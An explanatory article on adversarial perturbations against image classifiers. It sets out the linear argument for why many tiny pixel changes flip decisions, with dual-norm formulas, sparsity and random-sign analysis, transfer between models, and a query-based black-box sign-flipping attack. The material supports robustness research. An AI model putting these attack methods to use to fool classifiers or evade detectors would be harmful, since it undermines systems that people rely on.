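# Adversarial perturbations from many small input changes, and the role of input dimension

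## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to a machine-learning system's input to turn a correct output into a wrong one. The best-known cases concern image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "bear" and "truck". For example, an attacker changes every pixel of a bear photograph so slightly that it looks the same to people, but the classifier now outputs "truck". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. One photograph can hold more than a hundred thousand numbers, so the attacker can make a great many tiny changes at once. For about a decade, researchers have disagreed over how much of the effect comes from the number of changes and how much comes from the way classifiers learn or the data they learn from.

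### From an image to a vector

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A greyscale pixel holds one whole number, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) treats an image as an array of width by height by colour channels. Writing all the numbers in one row gives a vector x, whose length is the input dimension n. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for the ImageNet collection, has n = 150,528. Programs often divide every value by 255 to put it between 0 and 1, which makes one grey level equal to 1/255, or about 0.004.

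A classifier turns this vector into a score. In the simplest case, with two classes and a linear rule, the program multiplies each input value by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. This gives the score w·x + b, and its sign determines the class. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, and the margin of a correctly classified input is the distance of its score from zero. With more than two classes, the program computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is then the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

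Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, using the input gradient, which lists how fast the score or the loss rises as each input value increases. The gradient of a linear score is w for every image, but the gradient of a deep network, which computes its scores through many successive layers of simple operations, differs from one image to the next. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a vector with n entries, to the input x and succeeds if x + δ lies on the wrong side of the boundary while δ stays within an agreed size limit.

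### Three norms and the conversion between them

A norm assigns a single size to a whole vector. For example, an image of three values might have the perturbation δ = (2, −1, 2), in grey levels. The max norm of δ, its largest absolute entry, is 2. The 1-norm, the sum of the absolute entries, is 5. The 2-norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Under a max norm budget ε, the attacker can change every value at once, each by up to ε. Under a 1-norm budget, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, compare the result to salt-and-pepper noise and contrast it with the faint, image-wide blur that the other two norms usually produce. But 1-norm attacks don't need to be concentrated to succeed. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need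 Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped each pixel change at 4/255 in a 1-norm attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and the success rate fell only from 89.43% to 85.51%.

Suppose now that every entry of δ equals +ε or −ε. The max norm is ε whatever the size of the image. The 2-norm is the square root of n terms of size ε², which is ε√n, and the 1-norm is εn. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, this gives:

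| Input | n | Max norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |

Turning one input value from black to white has a 2-norm of 1, and doing so to 148 values has a 2-norm of 12.2. A shift of eight grey levels across the photograph has the same 2-norm as changing those 148 values. The shift's 2-norm grows as √n, but so does the distance from an all-black to an all-white image, which is 388 for the photograph. The shift therefore covers 3.1% of that distance at every image size. Whether it counts as large depends on what it is compared with, and for the same reason a 2-norm means little without the image size. When Biggio and colleagues attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot, the changes became barely visible at a 2-norm above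 150 to 200 grey levels, and Biggio and Roli note that this threshold holds only for images of the size used in that attack.

### How the phenomenon came to light

Two groups independently found gradient-based adversarial examples in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They picked a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest 2-norm that would produce it, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. In their examples for AlexNet, a leading network of the time, AlexNet classified every altered picture as "ostrich". They reported distortion as the 2-norm divided by √n, which removes the dependence on image size. The average over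 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels per value. For an image with 150,528 values, this is a 2-norm of about 2.5.

The other group came from computer security, where researchers had shown as early as 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear spam filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, generalised the idea by using gradient descent on the classifier's score to move an input across the decision boundary. On MNIST they allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, a little over six per pixel if spread evenly, and a linear classifier mistook a "3" for a "7" although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. They also attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that used about 100 keyword counts, and adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the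 linear version almost every time. This second attack repeatedly raised the count with the largest weight, so it needed neither a high input dimension nor many small changes.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that one lies close to almost any image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, or fractions. A number drawn at random from the real line is practically never a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrated the analogy with a toy classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers, which is right for every irrational number and wrong for every fraction. It makes no errors on randomly drawn numbers,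 but there are errors arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin observed that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The only explanation proposed had been the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, meaning that their output can bend sharply over short distances.

The original measurements already gave reason to doubt that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. Some of the MNIST models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked were linear, and their flat boundaries leave no room for such pockets. It took an average distortion of 0.062 to make one of them misclassify every training image, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. These changes, roughly 16 grey levels, were far larger than the ones that worked on AlexNet, so the comparison does not show that the MNIST and AlexNet examples share a cause. The examples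 also transferred between models to some extent. Perturbations computed for a network trained on one half of the MNIST data caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, and 43% when enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. There would be little reason to expect this transfer if the pockets were accidents of a single training run.

Security researchers, meanwhile, had suspected that nonlinearity protected classifiers. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 study in which the best available attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. That attack was suited to linear classifiers, and once attackers followed the gradient of the nonlinear score, detectors of that type failed too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then reversed the nonlinearity hypothesis, arguing that networks are vulnerable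 because they behave too linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up.

### What "near-imperceptible" means in practice

Goodfellow and colleagues based the budget on the precision of image files. An 8-bit file stores each value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to a change smaller than one level. This argument doesn't cover the budgets experimenters commonly use, 4/255 or 8/255, which let every value change by up to four or eight levels. Only tests with people can determine whether changes of that size are visible.

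One such test appears in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025). For each budget, 26 volunteers looked at 30 pairs of face photographs, with the original beside the altered version, and said which one was altered or that the two were the same. They performed at chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Changes are easier to spot side by side than in ordinary viewing, where nobody has the original at hand, but the result does put 8/255 near the edge of visibility. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference that compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures. Perturbations of 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, against 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. In *RAID*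 (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS value rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

No norm matches how people judge the similarity of images. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is hard to notice but has a large norm, while a change with a small norm, such as removing a few important edges, can alter what a picture shows. Tanay and Griffin note that changing one corner pixel by ε gives the same max norm as changing every pixel by ε. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no p-norm fits human judgements, and neither do several alternatives, including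 a distance computed from a deep network. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had.

Learned measures may do somewhat better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, one such measure, tracks visibility more closely than the 2-norm does, even when its underlying network is untrained. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) showed that imperceptible perturbations can also reverse the similarity judgments of such measures, so they are a doubtful way to judge the size of adversarial perturbations. Norms remain in use largely because they are simple to compute and reason about.

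Benchmarks also assume that a change of 8/255 never alters the class a person would name. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes this for small colour pictures. A fair number of the perturbations that fooled one unusually robust model also changed what the picture looked like to a person. The note gives no count, however, and describes its measurements as preliminary.

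### Whether small perturbations sway people

A change that people don't notice might still influence their choices. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image. Many of their images were visibly strange, such as patterns resembling television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options.

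Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used perturbations much closer to those in the machine-learning literature. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between its true class and the perturbation's target class. The perturbation budget was large, at 32 grey levels. As a control, the team flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size but largely destroys its effect on networks. People's error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. This could be merely because the upright perturbation covered up useful detail.

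The next three experiments had no time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with nearly 400 online participants in each. People saw two altered versions of one image and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the images showed cats, and the perturbations made them more or less cat-like to a set of networks. In another, the image showed something else, and one version carried a cat perturbation while the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. In the last, the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes. In all three, participants tended to pick the version that the networks also favoured, by 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split where the images showed cats and by 5 to 7 in the other two experiments.

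Each experiment has a weakness that another addresses. A cat might look more cat-like because the perturbation sharpened it, and a mirrored perturbation might be less visible than the original. Neither objection explains why, in the experiment with two wrong classes, people answered differently about the same pair of images depending on the question. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is odd enough for people to interpret the question differently. The team also optimised the images against six networks at once and made them withstand rotation, rescaling and shifting, which is more than a typical attack requires. An ordinary perturbation computed for one network might influence people less.

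Even two grey levels had a reliable but very small effect. In the experiment with two wrong classes, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time at that size, whereas a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, people made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

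## How small changes add up in a linear score

Adding a perturbation δ to the input x of a linear classifier changes the score from w·x + b to w·(x + δ) + b, which is the old score plus w·δ. The attacker therefore only has to make w·δ, the sum of each entry of δ times its weight, as large as the budget allows. This sum doesn't depend on x, so the same perturbation shifts the score of every input by the same amount.

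### The largest shift under a max norm budget

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input value by up to ε. Where the weight is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way, the entry adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. In symbols, δ = ε sign(w), where sign(w) has +1 for each positive weight, −1 for each negative weight and 0 for each weight of zero. Adding up all n entries gives

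w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the 1-norm of w. An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign and gets a shift of −ε‖w‖₁. For example, with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the best perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). It adds 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008, which is 0.01 times the 1-norm of 0.8.

No permitted perturbation raises the score more than the sign perturbation. For any permitted δ, wᵢδᵢ ≤ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε|wᵢ|, so the whole sum is at most ε‖w‖₁, and the sign perturbation reaches that limit. The argument is short because the max norm limits each entry separately, so changing one pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

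Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the result in terms of the mean absolute weight m. Since ‖w‖₁ = mn, the shift is εmn. They pointed out that the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the shift can grow in proportion to n. This happens if m stays the same as inputs are added. Lecture notes from MIT make the weaker claim that a weight vector with many entries usually has a large 1-norm. The signs of the input changes matter as much as their number, since changes of ±ε with random signs mostly cancel.

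### The rule for other norms

The same question has an answer for every p-norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives it from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products. If the p-norm of δ may be at most ε, the largest possible shift is ε times the q-norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual norm of the p-norm. Three cases cover nearly all attacks in the literature:

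| Norm that limits δ | Best perturbation | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ±ε in every entry, with the sign of its weight | ε times the 1-norm of w |
| 2-norm | Entries proportional to the weights | ε times the 2-norm of w |
| 1-norm | The whole of ε on the input with the largest absolute weight | ε times the largest absolute weight |

For the 2-norm, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a δ of fixed length raises the score most when it points along w. The 1-norm limits the total change across inputs, and changing input i by one unit changes the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker should put the entire change into an input where |wᵢ| is largest. The early attack on PDF detectors, which kept raising the keyword count with the largest weight, followed this rule.

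*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the lowest score an attacker can force as w·x minus ε times the dual norm of w. A classifier is safe at x if that score is still on the correct side of the boundary.

### The smallest budget that flips a decision

To overturn a decision, the attacker has to push the score to zero and slightly beyond, which takes a shift of at least |w·x + b|. The largest shift available is ε‖w‖₁. Setting the two equal gives the smallest budget per input value that reaches the boundary:

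ε* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

The sign perturbation overturns the decision if the budget is any larger than this, and no perturbation can overturn it if the budget is smaller. If the budget is measured in another norm, the dual norm of w replaces the 1-norm. For the 2-norm, this gives the ordinary distance from a point to a plane. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack on deep networks, starts from the 2-norm case, where the smallest perturbation moves the input straight to the nearest point on the boundary.

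In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) take a classifier with b = 0 and change each input value by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁ against the sign of its weight. This is twice the minimum change, so the score moves from w·x to −w·x, which is equally far from zero on the wrong side.

Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the score and ‖w‖₁ by ten, which leaves ε* unchanged. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the score relative to ‖w‖₁, not on the score alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this freedom of scale to find the most robust linear classifier for a linearly separable training set. It rescales each candidate so that the smallest margin of any training example is 1. The smallest perturbation that can flip the example with that margin then has size 1 divided by the dual norm of w, so the most robust candidate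 is the one with the smallest dual norm.

With more than two classes, the correct class's lead over each rival is a linear score whose weights are the correct class's weights minus the rival's. The formula for ε* gives a value for each rival, and the smallest of these is the perturbation size the attacker needs.

A flipped decision is an error only if the true class has stayed the same. Petersen and Zech assume that the true class is also given by a linear rule, with its own weight vector. Moving an image a distance d straight towards the classifier's boundary then brings it closer to the true boundary by only d times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the move flips the decision but the image started further than this from the true boundary, its true class is unchanged and the result is an adversarial example. If the two rules coincide, every flip also changes the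 true class, so no adversarial examples exist, even when a large ‖w‖₁ makes decisions easy to flip.

### An example with equal weights

Suppose all n weights have size 1/√n, some positive and some negative. The 2-norm of w is then 1 for every n, and its 1-norm is n times 1/√n, which is √n. A perturbation of one grey level per value, ε = 1/255, shifts the score by √n/255. The last column of the table gives the flipping budget ε* for an image whose score is 1.

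| Input | n | Size of each weight | Shift at one grey level | Budget to flip a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.0357 | 0.11 | 9.1 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.0180 | 0.22 | 4.6 grey levels |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 1.52 | 0.66 grey levels |

Changing one value in the photograph by one grey level moves the score by about 0.00001. Changing all 150,528 values this way moves it by 1.52, which is enough to overturn a score of 1. The same change to an MNIST digit would reduce a score of 1 by only about a ninth.

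The shift grows here as √n rather than n because the weights shrink as inputs are added. If each weight kept its MNIST size of 0.0357, the shift for the photograph would be about 21. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a shift that grows in proportion to n, which corresponds to this case of constant weight size.

In the table, the perturbation that flips a score of 1 has a 2-norm of 1 at every image size, because the 2-norm of w is always 1. More inputs only let the attacker spread this fixed length over more values, so that each one has to change less. The table's figures also depend on the clean score staying at 1 as the image grows, but real scores may grow too. Tanay and Griffin call the formal version of the linear argument "not convincing".

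### Dense and sparse weights

The number of inputs has no effect unless the classifier uses them. If only one of the 150,528 weights is non-zero and it equals 1, the 2-norm of w is again 1, but so is the 1-norm. Changing every pixel by one grey level then shifts the score by 1/255, or about 0.004, because all the changes except one are multiplied by zero.

Between these extremes, a weight vector with k non-zero weights of equal size and a 2-norm of 1 has a 1-norm of √k, so the one-level shift is 0.04 for k = 100 and 0.39 for k = 10,000. For any weight vector with a 2-norm of 1, the 1-norm lies between 1 and √n, and it equals √n only when all weights have the same size.

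For a typical direction, the 1-norm is much closer to the upper end of its range. Petersen and Zech note that for a weight vector with a uniformly random direction, the 1-norm exceeds any fixed number with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. A short calculation with the normal distribution gives a 1-norm of about 0.8√n, so changing each pixel value in the photograph by one level could shift the score by about 1.2. Training doesn't choose directions at random, so this shows only that a large 1-norm requires no special arrangement of the weights.

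*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) tested the effect of sparsity on trained two-class linear models. Starting from ten dense models, the experimenters repeatedly set a third of the remaining weights to zero, until 99.74% of the weights were gone. Under max norm attacks with ε = 0.1, the sparser models tended to keep more of their accuracy. The average 2-norm of the perturbation needed to fool them stayed about the same or fell slightly. Both results held only until the pruning began to hurt accuracy on unaltered images. The dual-norm rule explains the difference, since sparsity lowers the 1-norm of w relative to its 2-norm, and only the max norm attack depends on the 1-norm.

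The ranking reverses against an attacker who changes only a few inputs, so a linear classifier's robustness depends on which norm limits the attacker. Under a 1-norm budget, the shift is ε times the largest absolute weight, which is 1 for the single-weight classifier and 0.0026 for the equal-weight one in the photograph example. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) found that this matters in real security applications. It compared versions of the support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide gap between the classes. A version that penalises the largest absolute weight, and so favours evenly spread weights, could drastically outperform the standard one against attacks on few inputs. The paper described the standard version as a good compromise where attacks on many inputs were more likely.

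A max norm attack with budget ε reduces each example's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so a designer can account for the attack by training on the reduced margins. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) works through a simple version, which picks the weight vector of 2-norm at most 1 with the largest average reduced margin. Let uᵢ be the average over the training set of input i times the label, with labels of +1 and −1. Weight i then contributes uᵢwᵢ − ε|wᵢ| to the average reduced margin. If |uᵢ| is smaller than ε, any non-zero weight makes this contribution negative, so the best choice is to ignore input i. This rule therefore produces sparse weights when many inputs have an average connection with the label weaker than ε.

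Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on reduced margins with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Both discourage a large 1-norm. But weight decay keeps penalising the weights however well the classifier does, whereas the reduction by ε‖w‖₁ happens inside the loss and stops mattering once the margins are large enough. If the model fits the data poorly to begin with, its margins may never get that large, and training on reduced margins makes the fit worse.

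A defender can also change the input and leave the weights dense. Natural data often have a sparse description, in which a few components carry most of the content. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) added a processing step that enforces such a description before the input reaches a linear classifier. They reported that this step reduced the effect of max norm perturbations, both in an analysis averaged over many possible classifiers and in experiments on MNIST.

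### Pixel limits and rounding

The derivation so far allows any real number as an input value. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an attacker can't darken a pixel that is already black. Each pixel can change by at most ε or its distance from the minimum or maximum value in the required direction, whichever is smaller. The best perturbation still follows the signs of the weights, because the limits apply to each pixel separately. The total shift becomes the sum of |wᵢ| times the largest allowed change in pixel i.

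Keeping pixels within the valid range barely reduces the shift in the score for a photograph with mostly intermediate brightness and a budget of one or a few levels. The reduction is much larger for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white and can move in only one direction. If the signs of the weights had no relation to which pixels are black, about half of the shift would be lost. For real images, the formula for ε* therefore gives a lower limit on the budget needed to flip the decision, and the attacker may need a larger one.

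Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit file also rounds every value to a whole grey level. This rounding does not alter a sign perturbation whose budget is a whole number of levels, because each value moves from one whole level to another. In the equal-weight photograph, flipping a score of 1 takes a change of 0.66 levels in every value, which an 8-bit file cannot store. But the attacker can produce the same shift in the score by changing about 98,900 of the 150,528 values by one full level and leaving the rest alone. This raises the max norm of the perturbation from 0.66 levels to one.

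Rounding can erase a perturbation designed for another norm. If an attacker spreads a 2-norm budget of 0.5 over the same photograph in proportion to the weights, the change comes to a third of a grey level per value, and rounding to the nearest level restores the original image exactly. To keep the effect, the attacker would again have to concentrate the change on fewer values.

### Threes and sevens

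Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear argument by training a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Logistic regression computes a linear score and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, so the sign of the score still determines the class. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits altered by a sign perturbation with ε = 0.25.

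As the proof above shows, the sign perturbation is exactly the worst one within the max norm budget for this model. The attack added one pattern to every digit of one class and subtracted it from every digit of the other. By the formula for ε*, nearly every digit the model had classified correctly must have had a score smaller than 0.25 times ‖w‖₁. A classifier can thus misclassify fewer than 2% of ordinary digits while almost all of them lie within a max norm distance of 0.25 from its boundary.

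The 0.25 change allowed per pixel in this experiment is easy to see. It is about 64 grey levels, eight times the 8/255 that is already near the edge of visibility in photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that MNIST pixels essentially record either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a band of values 0.5 wide around each. People also read the altered digits without difficulty. The errors are therefore genuine, but the experiment doesn't show that invisible changes can overturn a linear digit classifier. Earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues suggest they can't, since their linear MNIST model needed changes of roughly 16 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the attacked model also subtracts the full ε‖w‖₁ without accounting for the pixel range. On digits that are mostly pure black and white, a perturbation confined to valid values would shift the score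 less at the same ε.

The pattern, a 28 by 28 grid of plus and minus signs, doesn't look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues called the general effect "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocuous, for instance in the last binary digit of every pixel, where a viewer won't notice it but a program written for the scheme can extract it. A linear classifier resembles such a program because it adds up the input values with fixed weights, so a faint pattern that matches those weights can affect the score more than much stronger content that doesn't. The steganography is accidental because nobody designed the classifier to read hidden messages.

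Suppose half of the weights in the equal-weight photograph are positive and half are negative. Brightening the whole picture by 50 grey levels, assuming no value reaches white, raises half of the products and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. But adding one grey level where the weight is positive and subtracting one where it is negative shifts the score by 1.52.

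## Why random noise of the same size has little effect

Suppose the attacker chooses the sign of each change by coin toss instead of using the weights. Every input value still moves by ε, so the perturbation has the same max norm, 1-norm and 2-norm as the sign perturbation. Its effect on a linear score is usually far smaller, because most of the changes' effects on the score cancel.

### Aligned and random signs

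Input i adds either +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| to the score, with equal probability. This contribution has mean zero and variance ε²wᵢ². The variances of independent contributions add, so the total shift has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times that standard deviation.

For weights of equal size, this ratio is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the weights for the photograph are equal in size and have a 2-norm of 1, changing every value by one grey level shifts the score by 1.52 when the signs of the changes match those of the weights, and typically by 0.004 when the signs are random. The typical shift from random signs depends only on ε and the 2-norm of w, so it is the same for any image size. If only one weight is non-zero, the ratio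 is 1 and random noise moves the score as far as an attack does.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, limits how often a random shift can be large. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a version for random signs, in which the probability of a shift of at least t standard deviations in either direction is at most 2exp(−t²/2). At five standard deviations, this is about 7.5 in a million. Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2013), in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables*, proved that the probability in one direction is at most about 3.18 times that of a normal distribution, which lowers the figure for both directions to 1.8 in a million. Both bounds hold for any weights. Overturning a score of 1 in the photograph with random changes of one grey level would take a shift of 255 standard deviations,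 which has a probability below 1 in 10^14,000 by Hoeffding's bound.

### When only some of the signs are right

An attacker who doesn't know the weights exactly may still get more than half of the signs right. If the weights have equal size and a fraction p of the signs is right, the correct changes contribute p times the full shift and the wrong ones take away 1 − p times the full shift. This leaves (2p − 1)ε‖w‖₁. For the photograph, the result is:

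| Signs right | Share of the full shift | Multiple of the typical random shift | Budget to flip a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 7.8 | 33 grey levels |
| 55% | 10% | 39 | 6.6 grey levels |
| 65% | 30% | 116 | 2.2 grey levels |
| 75% | 50% | 194 | 1.3 grey levels |
| 100% | 100% | 388 | 0.66 grey levels |

Getting 51% of the signs right means getting about 1,500 more right than half of the 150,528. The advantage per pixel is tiny, but coin tosses would do this well less than once in 10^13 attempts. The attack is still weak because it requires a change of 33 grey levels, which is easy to see. At 65%, the required change is a little over two levels.

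With unequal weights, the signs of the largest weights matter most. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, measured this on deep networks, where the input gradient takes the place of w for small changes. They perturbed 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the correct gradient signs for some input values and random signs for the rest. Correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest gradients were enough to produce a misclassification rate of about 70%.

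They also built an attack that finds the signs without access to the gradient. It starts with random signs, flips all of them, and keeps the flip only if the loss rises. It then does the same with each half of the image, each quarter, and so on. Each flip it keeps brings the signs a little closer to matching those of the gradient. Against a standard MNIST network, the attack needed 12 queries on average.

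### Why perturbations transfer between models

Partial alignment may explain transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one model also fools another. Two models trained for the same task can have different weights, but if the signs of those weights agree more often than chance, a perturbation aligned with the first model is partly aligned with the second. Making the perturbation larger can compensate for the incomplete alignment. This is consistent with early measurements by Szegedy and colleagues, whose transferred perturbations fooled the second network far more often when enlarged.

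Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that, to fool a second model, a perturbation only needs a positive dot product with that model's loss gradient and a large enough ε. To explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, they hypothesized that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits for a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They then ran the digits through two shallow models, a softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to many classes) and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an input's distance from stored templates. On digits that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap came from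 the two models' different error rates. Among digits that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

The higher figure for the softmax classifier supports the linear hypothesis. But the RBF network isn't a linear model, and it still agreed in over half of the shared errors. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the figure would be 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly. The agreement may also arise because some digits resemble each other, so that any classifier tends to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and they claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

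In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 image networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They optimised each perturbation to get 20 images of one class classified as another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Perturbations added to the networks' internal values mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. The pixel budgets, from 0.25 upwards, were larger than the usual 8/255, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer at barely visible sizes.

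Gupta and colleagues explain the difference using two networks that compute the same function but whose internal values are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the pixels has the same effect on both. An internal change aligned with the first network points in an effectively random direction for the second, so it fails there for the same reason as random noise. If the rotation is random and there are H internal values, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. For H = 512, the typical fraction is about 4%, and the change is as likely to help the correct class as to harm it.

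The measured similarity between models' gradients does not consistently match how often perturbations transfer between them. The usual measure is the cosine between two models' input gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models based on the wiring of the fly's visual system with six conventional image networks. At a fixed perturbation budget, 61% of perturbations transferred between fly models, whose gradients had a mean cosine of 0.14. Between conventional networks of the same size, 50% transferred, although the mean cosine was −0.08. When perturbations were scaled to the smallest size that fooled the source model, the fly models had the lower transfer rate, at 15% against 29%.

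A cosine close to zero doesn't rule out partial alignment. With equal weights, 51% agreement in sign gives a cosine of 0.02, which is enough to matter when n is large. But this can't explain a negative average unless some of the cases averaged are positive. The average also comes from only three pairs of networks, each measured under four conditions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also cautions that the cosine counts all pixels as active, even where a model ignores many of them.

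Other work suggests that what models share depends on how they were built and trained. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends strongly on whether two detectors share a pretrained base network or training data, but it didn't measure gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its current loss. Perturbations made on adversarially trained models transferred to a wider range of architectures than those made on ordinary models, apparently because adversarial training makes different networks rely on more similar features.

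### Random directions and curved boundaries

The √n gap also appears when perturbations are measured in the 2-norm. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the boundary runs along w. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and w is typically about 1/√n, so moving one unit in that direction brings the input only about 1/√n units closer to the boundary. Crossing the boundary that way takes about √n times the shortest distance.

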